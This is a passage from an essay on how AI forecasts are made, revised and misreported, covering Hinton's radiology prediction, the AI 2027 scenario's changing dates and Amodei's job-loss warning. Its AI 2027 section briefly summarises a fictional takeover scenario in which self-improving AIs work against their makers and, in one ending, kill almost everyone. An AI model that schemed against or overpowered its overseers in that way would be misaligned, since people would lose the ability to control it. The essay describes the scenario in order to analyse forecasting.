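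### Hinton's correction and the sceptics' case

*Is the Singularity Near?* reports that Hinton modified his view within months of the conference, after learning how much radiologists do besides interpreting scans. The correction that received the most attention came in May 2025, when he told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is a generous reading of his 2016 statement, since advice to stop training radiologists concerns the whole job.

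Hinton's newer forecasts are harder to check because the accounts of them include no date by which they should come true. In 2025 he expected a combination of AI and a radiologist to interpret most medical images. In June 2026 he expected AI to read nearly all scans, with radiologists perhaps consulted on a few difficult ones, and did not know whether there would be more or fewer radiologists.

Sceptics now cite Hinton's forecast to argue against other warnings about AI. Fortune suggests it may show that warnings of job losses from AI are "oversold", and The Decoder calls it a lesson in humility. When Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the dangers of AI, a commenter in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* offered it as the one prediction to judge him by.

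Hinton's failed forecast is meaningful evidence about how reliable his confidence is. Suppose half of all forecasters are well calibrated and the other half are overconfident. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls an outcome obvious, it fails to happen one time in 20. For an overconfident forecaster, it fails to happen half the time. After a single failure, the chance that a forecaster is overconfident rises from 50% to 91%. Listeners have good reason to discount Hinton's certainty about dates, much as people in the weather experiments trusted a forecaster less after an error.

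The case is much weaker evidence about whether AI will reach a given ability. Boys Who Cried AI quotes Hinton's claim that deep learning would do better than radiologists, then marks it wrong mainly because the number of American radiologists has grown. But that number could have grown even if software had overtaken every radiologist in 2021, provided that hospitals ordered enough extra scans. Judging a forecast of ability requires testing the software. Such tests do count against Hinton's five-year date, but one researcher's mistake does not show that others also predict dates that are too early. Surveys show that AI researchers as a group have also had to move their predicted dates earlier. An archive of failures cannot show whether forecasts are more often too early or too late, because it leaves out those that came true or were too cautious.

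Gans makes a more careful argument about employment, comparing radiologists to the canary in a coal mine. A living canary shows that the air is safe, although a dead one may have died of something else. Radiology looked especially exposed to AI but is thriving, so he thinks people should be more confident that AI will not displace workers elsewhere.

The comparison with other jobs works only if radiologists were at least as vulnerable to AI as other workers. Their scans suited deep learning unusually well, but they also had varied duties, legal responsibility for diagnoses and patients who could benefit from more scans. Hinton argues that call-centre workers lack that last protection, since people won't call much more often about their bills if answering the calls gets cheaper. His interviewer replied that companies using AI for simple requests now let staff spend longer on difficult ones.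 Who is right depends on the demand for customer service, which can't be inferred from the number of radiologists. Assessing Dario Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs likewise requires evidence about those jobs.

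## The AI 2027 scenario and its changing dates

Hinton made his forecast about radiologists in a few spoken sentences, whereas *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a long month-by-month story supported by charts, footnotes and statistical models. The project stated its uncertainty from the start and has revised its forecasts in public since. Its experience shows how much control careful forecasters keep over a date after putting it in a title.

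### From a 2021 essay to a dated story

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that predicted the next five years of AI year by year. Scott Alexander, a blogger who later helped write *AI 2027*, lists some of the essay's errors in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022, and he expected a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. Alexander still considers the essay, written before ChatGPT existed, a largely accurate history. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, calls the predictions "frighteningly accurate". But one success is a short track record, and people went back to the essay because its predictions had done well.

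OpenAI hired Kokotajlo after the essay. He broke with the company in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview published in August 2026 but conducted several months earlier, Lifland told Filan that he had already written a first draft in early 2024. The team wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which groups simulated the development of AGI, and collected comments from more than 100 people. Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

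In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2027 its systems can do almost all of its programming, and China steals one of them. The AIs keep improving themselves, and by the end of the year they are far better than people at every intellectual task. In October a whistleblower leaks evidence that the newest system is working against its makers, and a committee has to decide whether the company should slow down. If the company races on, the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. If it slows down, people narrowly keep control, but a small group holds most of the power.

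### Why the authors chose detail

Lifland told Filan that many people talked about an AI takeover without working out what would actually happen. A concrete story lets readers point to the step they disagree with. He also thought it would reach more people, because the danger "feels more pressing or real" in a scenario than in an abstract argument. The experiments on jobs give some support for this, since bare dates had little effect on readers. But nobody has compared the effect of the *AI 2027* story with that of a plain statement of the same forecast.

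Detail makes a story less likely to come true. AI 2027 had to give the AIs specific goals, for example, and Lifland recalled putting the chance of those goals at perhaps 10% or 20%. If AGI had a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and the AIs had an independent 15% chance of having the goals in the story, the chance of both would be only 3%. Including the theft, the leak and the committee would lower it further.

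Choosing the likeliest event at every point would not solve the problem. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. An author who always picks the likelier outcome will write an uneventful story, but over two years the chance of at least one such event is

1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%.

A story without a shock is therefore slightly less likely than one with a shock, although any particular shock remains improbable. Lifland thought in hindsight that AI 2027 should perhaps have included more strange events, even though they would have given critics more to mock.

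AI 2027 has a second ending partly because its authors worried that readers would think them more confident than they were if the story had only one. They also wanted to show what success might look like, but found it hard to write a plausible good ending that didn't depend on luck.

### What they said about 2027

The authors disclosed at publication that most of them did not expect AGI as early as 2027. In the first footnote on the front page, which Kokotajlo quotes in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, they wrote that their median dates were somewhat later and that the story showed "something like our mode", meaning the most likely single year. Alexander subtitled his launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve themselves, was 2027 when the project began and 2028 by publication. The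 authors kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year and because, as Alexander admitted, it would have been annoying to change.

Alexander suggested reading *AI 2027* as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had about a one-in-five chance of moving at least that quickly. The most likely year could still be 2027, as in the invented forecast, where it had an 18% chance.

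Other statements were easier to misread. In *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a *New York Times* column republished by The Star, Kokotajlo predicted AIs "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so", with no probability attached in that quotation. A box in AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) describes AI's rise during 2027, from doing most of an engineer's job to surpassing everyone, as "roughly our median guess". The authors apparently meant how long the rise would take, since they added that it could be up to five times slower or faster, but a reader could easily think they meant the year.

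On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, AI 2027 added a note to its introduction. In it, the team said that they did not know when AGI would arrive and that they had considered 2027 the most likely year.

### The forecasts since publication

The group uses several milestones. An Automated Coder is AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI good enough at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. This is what the group means by AGI in the table.

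| Published | Milestone | Statistic | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Median | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | Median | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | AGI | Median | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Median | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median | November 2027 | January 2030 |
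| August 2026 | Automated Coder | 10th to 90th percentile | January 2027 to April 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely year, without a deliberate slowdown | 2027 | 2027 |
| November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Chance before 2028 (all authors) | 35–65% | 35–65% |

Over nine months in 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved back by about two and a half years, far more than an uneventful year would explain. Lifland's median became about three and a half years later. He attributes part of the change to corrections to the model behind the forecast, which outside critics helped prompt.

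The critics' main target was an assumption about how quickly AI would learn to handle longer tasks. The model used METR's measure of ability, the length of the tasks that an AI can complete, and gave 45% weight to the possibility that each doubling of that length would take less time than the one before. In that version, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less. An infinite number of doublings would then fit into

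4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months,

however short the tasks that AI could do at the start. Lifland defended the general idea to Filan, on the grounds that an AI better than people at every task would have no upper limit on this measure. But he acknowledged that the shape of the curve was very hard to estimate, and that titotal, a pseudonymous critic, had made some good points, which led the group to adjust the model.

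In April 2026 the dates began to move earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that new models had continued METR's fast recent trend, so Kokotajlo now thought task length was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. He also lowered the task length required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because of how capable Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was. At 4 months per doubling, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The group's medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

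*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method that depends less on task length and starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that they already worked twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. If the gain doubles every 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest, the date is around the end of November 2027. If AI currently speeds programmers up by only 4%, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the date is the spring of 2030.

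Such calculations help readers see where a date comes from, but forecasters can still disagree about the inputs. In August, Kokotajlo's middle 80% of outcomes spanned just over three years and Lifland's more than 43, although they had worked on the same model for over a year. The August forecasts all assumed that companies would move as fast as technically feasible, so a law or an agreed pause could make a forecast look too early even if it was accurate under that assumption.

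### How a revision became a postponement

At the end of 2025 the group launched a website with its new model. News outlets then reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date for the end of humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of the *Guardian*'s story, reports that the forecast for fully autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s. It gives a "new horizon" of 2034 for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at everything. The trade site TechCentral.ie repeated the account in *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026), with a subheading that moved the "doomer scenario" to 2030.

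In its January correction, the AI Futures Project traced most of the supposed delay to mismatched figures. The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had compared the old most likely year with a date from the new model. The model's opening page showed Lifland's settings, but the newspapers attributed its dates to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's own median for an Automated Coder was late 2029, not the early 2030s.

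The website's opening dates were not Lifland's medians either. They came from a single run of the model with every input set to its median, which can give a very different date from the median of many runs. Suppose AI must pass through two stages, each equally likely to take one, two or six years. Each stage has a median of two years, so a single run with median inputs gives four years. But the two stages can combine in nine equally likely ways, and five of them take seven years or more, so the median total is seven years. Lifland told Filan that his median for superintelligence was probably 2036, two years after the date newspapers reported.

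The forecasts moved by between one and three years when each measure is compared with its own earlier value. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. According to Lifland, the most likely year moved from 2027 to 2028 or 2029 for both men. A headline that compared 2027 with 2034 made the change look like seven years.

*Inc.* made a cruder mistake in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), which opens with the claim that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives months after that date, and people die in only one of the two endings, in 2030. The journalist may have confused the date with April 2025, when the scenario was published. The authors had included the second ending partly to avoid seeming too sure, but it evidently did not prevent this misreading.

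The body of the *Guardian* article was more careful than its headline, which exaggerated the change. Its reporter noted that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines, and quoted Kokotajlo's statement that the group's forecasts had been later than 2027 even at publication. The group accepted some responsibility, since it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely years very prominently. It has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default on the website because journalists kept attributing Lifland's to him despite a label next to the graph.

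The corrections did not stop the error from spreading. On 12 October, Voss (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Neither year had been his median at the time in question, and 2034 was a date for superintelligence. Voss dated the revision to January but presented it as Kokotajlo's current view. The group had since moved its forecasts earlier, in April and again in August, when Kokotajlo gave even odds of an Automated Coder by November 2027.

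### The case against the title

The political reaction began before the newspapers' mistakes. In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims that AGI is near, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry and felt misled. Marcus thought that officials had built national policy around a fantasy. Kokotajlo's group lists Marcus among the people who reviewed its text before publication.

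Marcus had argued from the start that the future had a "very small probability" of matching the story exactly. He was right, and the authors would agree, but the same is true of any detailed story about the future, so it is little evidence about whether AGI could arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo still gave that about a 20% chance in early 2026. After the November post, Marcus wrote that AGI "ain't actually coming in 2027", treating a forecast that had become less likely as one that had already failed, more than a year before anyone could know.

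Marcus also objects that such scenarios are practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which can raise more money if investors think AGI is close. The authors plainly do not want to help the companies do this, since they now call for a pause in frontier development. But a scenario can help a company raise money whatever its authors intend, and investors may remember the predicted date better than the warning.

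Several people in the AI safety community objected to the title because many readers would remember nothing else about the forecast. Krishnan's complaint is strongest on this point. A policy adviser could reasonably take a report called *AI 2027* to be a prediction about 2027, and might not expect a footnote to contain the authors' real estimate. The authors reply that the footnote was on the front page and that they mentioned their later dates in interviews. Kokotajlo also resisted renaming the scenario. He thought it would take a lot of effort to publicise something the group had said from the beginning, but accepted that it might be necessary.

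The reply shows that the group did not conceal its uncertainty. It doesn't address the complaint that the group stated that uncertainty where few people would look, while everyone who saw the title saw the year. Lifland came close to conceding this to Filan. He said the name had led people to focus on the date more than the group had expected, and that some had fixed on 2027 exactly or were annoyed to learn that it was not the median.

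### Grading their own predictions

Concrete stories have an advantage over vague warnings because people can check them as events unfold. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the first nine months of the story with what had happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule.

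| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on a test of fixing real software faults by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| A company worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI reached this value by October |
| Growth in the length of coding tasks AI can do | 1.04 times the pace of the intended forecast, 0.66 times that of the published graph |

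The last row has two results because the graph that the group published in April 2025 contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that AI was slightly ahead of schedule by the curve the group had meant to draw, but well behind schedule by the curve it published.

The overall figure depends on the method of averaging. Grouping similar predictions into categories first gives between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors graded their own work, so it is reassuring that they took their headline result from the method that gives the lowest figures. They also published a spreadsheet of every prediction. Because they chose what to predict and how to weigh it, an independent grader might reach a different figure.

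A pace of 65% means that events take about 1.5 times as long as the scenario predicted, not that the forecast was 65% correct. In the scenario, AI advances from automated programming to superintelligence between about 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives about 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they adjusted their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

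In July 2026 they added that newer data suggested progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which would shift the unadjusted window to between August 2027 and the end of 2028. In August they put the pace at 70–90%. A journalist could have used these figures to report clearly and accurately that events were running somewhat behind the scenario and that the gap was narrowing.

### The return to 2027

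In August the group also reported that its three ways of predicting an Automated Coder gave similar dates, which it took as a mildly encouraging sign that its forecasts were robust. Less than three months later it explained why its model had been wrong. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's November report on Anthropic that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate, five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

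A single surprise does not prove that a model is bad. Still, the authors published the figure, listed possible faults in the model and admitted that they had not reached firm conclusions about them, rather than blaming bad luck. The surprise shows that three methods can agree closely and still miss something important, because they share assumptions or draw on the same evidence.

The same caution applies to the November forecasts, because many of them rely on data from one company or on METR's assessment of it. Projecting recent trends in several ways gave dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher from July 2027 to mid-2028, and filtering the old model to match the new estimate gave February 2027. If the shared evidence overstates the acceleration, most of these dates are too early. Lifland and colleagues said they had rushed the post and might have made errors, but thought these were very unlikely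 to change their main conclusions.

The title of the group's post, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, again expressed more certainty than the forecast itself. "After all" also suggests that the group had predicted 2027 from the beginning, an impression it had spent January trying to correct.

### What the updates achieved and what the title cost

The regular updates made the group's forecasts much easier to check. Its January correction listed Kokotajlo's medians for AGI back to 2018, when he gave about 2070. His median fell to 2027 by the end of 2022, rose to the end of 2030, and then moved earlier again. Someone who followed only the 2025 revisions might expect the forecast date to keep moving later, but Kokotajlo's full record breaks that pattern. In Hohle and Teigen's experiments, such a break was enough to dispel the impression of a trend.

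The updates also let critics change the forecast. The group offered at least $100 for each error people found, and Lifland moved his median by two years in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model.

Publishing updates did much less for people who never visited the website. Voss's article shows that even a writer on the subject could miss two of them. The updates also did not clearly preserve trust. Krishnan, one of the readers the group most needed to reach, reacted to an honest revision as though it exposed a deception, the reaction forecasters fear. This is a single case, described by Marcus, and no pollster has asked the wider public whether the revisions made the group seem more honest or less competent.

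The benefits of the title are just as hard to isolate. *AI 2027* drew almost a million visitors within weeks, and Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland told Filan that the response was near the top of what he had expected. He thinks many people rightly concluded that AGI could come soon, though he was disappointed by how few wrote good alternative scenarios. But the story also benefited from Alexander's prose, a former OpenAI employee as lead author and a column in *The New York Times*. For a time, Kokotajlo preferred the title *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, which would have kept these advantages without making one year the standard for judging every later forecast. That title might also have attracted less attention.

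The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040* (July 2026), also has a year in its title, but it is a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040, not a forecast that it will arrive then. Someone who knows only the titles could conclude that the group has postponed its prediction by 13 years.

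## Dario Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs

The best-known AI timeline about work comes from one sentence in a news story. On 28 May 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported the view of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The sentence is the journalists' summary of an interview with Amodei, not a direct quotation. The five years end in May 2030, so the forecast may still come true.

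### What Amodei said and how he restated it

Amodei told Axios that most workers were "unaware that this is about to happen" and that AI companies had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He hoped to jolt the government and other AI companies into preparing, and he thought a successful warning would by itself leave workers a little better off.

The story gave no probability. "Could" can describe a 5% chance or a 60% chance, and a worker deciding whether to retrain would want to know which Amodei meant.

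The two figures are also separate claims, because losing half of entry-level office jobs would not be enough to produce 20% unemployment. Suppose that half of all jobs are white-collar and a quarter of those are entry-level. Eliminating half of those entry-level jobs would put about 6% of workers out of work. If none found another job, unemployment would rise from about 4% to about 10%. Karger and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which only about 20% of the labour force is white-collar, and unemployment would then stay below 7%. Unemployment near 20% would require AI to replace many senior staff too, or people who don't work in offices.

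In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the essay's prediction that AI "will disrupt" half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. "Will" is firmer than the earlier "could", but "disrupt" is much weaker than "wipe out", since a job can change a great deal without disappearing. The essay also restarted the five-year period, moving its end to January 2031. A calendar date would have been easier to check, because the deadline moves later each time a forecaster repeats "one to five years".

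Amodei sounded more hopeful in May 2026. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's coal use. If AI does 90% of a job, Amodei said, people will do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. Employment would then fall unless customers bought about ten times as much of the work. He added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies, which could leave too little time for demand to grow.

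A month later Amodei argued that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*. People who heard only one of these statements could have quite different ideas of what he expects, depending on which one they heard.

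### How the forecast changed in the press

On the day of the original story, Fortune (2025) kept "could" and the 10–20% range, but shortened the timeframe to "within five years". Shein (2025), in *Anthropic CEO*, kept "could" and the full timeframe in the text, but the headline said that AI "Will Soon Take" nearly half of the jobs. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang hits back at Anthropic CEO's warning* stated that the losses "will lead to unemployment spikes of 20%", presenting the top of the range as the forecast. Even Axios' *Jobs crisis in plain sight* (2025) described unemployment as "soaring" instead of repeating its own figures. By April 2026, Fortune (2026) was reporting that Amodei had said AI "will wipe out half" of these jobs, without giving a timeframe.

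Dropping "half" or "entry-level" distorts the claim even more. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches tool to monitor jobs lost to AI systems* (2026) reported a warning that *all* entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, and The Free Press Journal ran a similar headline. Ishtiaque's headline, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs* (2026), left out "entry-level". If a quarter of white-collar jobs are entry-level, the original claim covers one in eight white-collar jobs, while Ishtiaque's headline covers half of them.

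Journalists best preserved Amodei's hedges when they quoted him at length. Open Magazine's *AI Could Replace Entry-Level Jobs Soon, Warns Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* includes his remark that "it's hard to predict the future" and his view that there "may" be a serious employment crisis. But quoting him does not guarantee that the hedges are kept. The headline of Mark (2026), in *Recent college graduates just had their worst September since 2014*, presents as Amodei's own words the claim that half of entry-level lawyers, consultants and finance professionals "will be completely wiped out".

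In September 2026, Anthropic's economists published three scenarios for the US economy to 2030 instead of a single forecast. AI's effect ranged from something like that of the internet to an unprecedented boom, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The economists gave no probabilities and said that the scenarios were not predictions. Jassem's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026) took its headline from the most extreme of the three. In that scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9%, near the bottom of the range Amodei gave in 2025.

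### Replies from Nvidia and OpenAI

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says, Fortune (2025) reports. He accused Amodei of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had not said this, according to TechSpot. In April 2026 Huang called such forecasts "counter-productive, and in fact hurtful" and blamed them on a "God complex" among chief executives, according to The National (2026).

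Huang also argues that such warnings can create shortages of essential workers (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*). This is plausible, since surveys found that AI put some medical students off radiology, but applications to the specialty did not collapse.

Huang's other arguments are less convincing as replies to Amodei. He told reporters that blaming past layoffs on AI was "too lazy", because AI had only just become useful, according to CTV News. That may be right about the layoffs, but it doesn't show what AI will do by 2030. He also expects most people who lose their jobs to lose them to "somebody who uses AI", Fortune reports. But if one analyst with AI can do the work of two, the second still loses their job unless demand grows.

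Sam Altman's reply drew more attention because he admitted a mistake. At a bank's conference in Sydney on 26 May 2026, he said OpenAI had been roughly right about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, according to Commonwealth Bank's *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026). He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". He no longer expected a "jobs apocalypse", according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026).

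Konduparty (2026) quotes Altman as saying that people told him he could have saved the world "a lot of fear mongering". Altman still defended speaking early, arguing that companies should prefer "too much transparency and occasionally being wrong" because everyone has a stake in the outcome.

Altman was assessing his own expectations for mid-2026, not Amodei's forecast for 2030, and he still expects AI to displace more workers, according to Fortune. In the same week, Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah told a Vatican conference that there was "a real possibility" that AI would displace labour on a very large scale. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) presented the two companies as opponents and complained that their "hype and doom" left the public unable to know what was coming. But Altman and Olah could both be right, because Altman was describing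 what had happened so far and what he thought unlikely, while Olah was describing a possibility.

### What economists expect by 2030

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked economists how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and what unemployment would be in each case. Amodei's warning did not include these numbers. The table shows the economists' average probabilities and median unemployment forecasts.

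| | Overall | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | – | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Unemployment in 2030 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Unemployment in 2030, ages 20–24 | 9.5% | 9% | 10% | 11% |

In the rapid scenario, AI can outperform all paralegals, customer service agents and clerical workers, so the 6% does not reflect doubts about the technology. When the economists explained why capable AI would have modest effects on growth, they most often said that companies are slow to adopt new technology.

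Their median forecasts don't show a serious risk. When the researchers combined the economists' individual uncertainty, they found a 10% chance that fewer than 56.9% of adults would be working or looking for work by the start of 2030, down from 62.6% five years earlier. Among about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, that is a drop of more than 15 million people. A forecaster can therefore expect 5% unemployment and still agree that AI *could* cause a jobs crisis. Amodei gave no probability, so it is unclear how far he and the economists disagree.

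The sample is also small. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, but only 147 completed the survey, which took about eight hours, and 69 economists remained after eligibility checks.

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, divides forecasters into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large share of white-collar labour within roughly a decade. The "patient" expect change to take several decades, and the "excited" expect AI to create more work than it eliminates. Tawil places Amodei among the alarmed and quotes him as saying he would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for lost ones. The camps disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve and spread and how many new jobs it will create.

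Part of the patient camp's evidence is out of date. Tawil cites the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance projects. In March 2026 the best system matched or beat a human professional on 4.17% of them. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new Fable model reached 41.3%. The increase weakens the argument that AI can't do complex work, but not the argument that companies adopt it slowly. US unemployment did not rise as the scores improved, much as hospitals kept hiring radiologists while software got better at reading scans.

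### The jobs data so far

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026), down from 4.2% in June. *Fortune* reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026.

May 2030 is 42 months after November 2026. The US labour force has about 167 million people, so about 10 million more of them would have to be out of work for unemployment to reach even 10% by May 2030. That is 48 times the number of layoffs Goldman counted, so layoffs would have to increase enormously or hiring would have to collapse.

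Layoff counts, however, are a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs, because they can overstate or understate it. Sophia Velastegui, a former chief AI officer at Microsoft, told Axios that AI was becoming the convenient explanation for any cut in staff. Altman calls this "AI washing", according to Fortune. The counts also miss jobs that companies leave unfilled. If a firm has 100 junior posts and people stay in them for two years, it hires 50 people a year. If it then hires nobody for one year, it loses half of its junior posts without laying anyone off. The graduates it would have hired may go back to university or take worse jobs, and the unemployment rate counts neither group.

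Early signs would therefore show up in the hiring of young workers, and some have. Tawil reports that Stanford researchers found a 16% fall in employment among workers aged 22–25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed work. Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment. The Miami Herald cites a report that new-graduate hiring at the largest technology companies is nearly 50% below its pre-pandemic level, though much besides AI has changed since 2019.

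Other evidence makes it harder to blame AI. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found similar declines among young workers but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. They also cite Davis's finding that wages have not fallen in the American sectors most exposed to AI. Axios reports that job openings for software engineers on Indeed rose by more than 18% in the year to May 2026, while all openings fell by 4.3%. Programming is the office work that AI does best, so if AI were simply replacing workers, we would expect openings for software engineers to fall.

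Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, also saw no significant effect on the labour market as a whole. According to Lichtenberg, he reported in July 2026 that unemployment had not worsened more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, but he too noted weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs.

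The first year of Amodei's window has passed without anything like the effects he described, but his forecast runs to 2030, so the data neither confirm nor refute it. It will be easy to check whether unemployment reaches 10% by then. The claim about jobs will be harder to check because the original story did not define an entry-level white-collar job or explain whether new jobs would offset lost ones.

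### Whether the warning is advertising

Many critics consider these warnings a sales pitch. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning about extinction can be sincere and still advertise how powerful the product is (Serazio, 2026). The link between warning and advertising is more direct for jobs, because some employers want to buy software that can replace a junior analyst. Amodei gave his 2025 interview after a day on stage promoting Claude's ability to write code.

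Before its stock-market debut in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that knowledge workers had produced more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025. Scherer (2026), in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn’t Nigh*, interprets this as a claim that AI could do virtually all of that work. The passage Scherer quotes is milder, since it describes making those workers more productive. Still, a figure that attracts investors could easily frighten knowledge workers.

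Amodei's defenders can reply that the warnings also work against Anthropic's interests. In the 2025 interview he suggested that the government collect perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models, and added, "Obviously, that's not in my economic interest." Anthropic has since published *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), which calls for better ways to detect disruption. Warnings also add to public hostility when most Americans already suspect AI companies of wanting to replace workers. Lichtenberg suggests that Amodei may have softened his tone in May 2026 because the warnings were politically damaging or because he had changed his mind.

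These costs are real but easy to overstate. A proposed tax costs Anthropic nothing until a legislature passes it, and a tax on every AI company would not put Anthropic at a disadvantage to its rivals. Huang's accusation implies that strict rules might help Anthropic by keeping competitors out. But Huang and Altman have interests of their own. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need, and OpenAI has been preparing to sell shares, so both companies could lose money if frightened governments slowed the industry. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warning because of self-interest has the same reason to discount Huang's and Altman's reassurance.

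How much a warning should change a listener's mind depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance of mass job losses by 2030, then hears one of two hypothetical speakers warn of them.

| Speaker | Chance of warning if losses are coming | Chance of warning if they are not | Ratio | Listener's belief afterwards |
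|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI company | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Independent economist | 50% | 5% | 10 | 71% |

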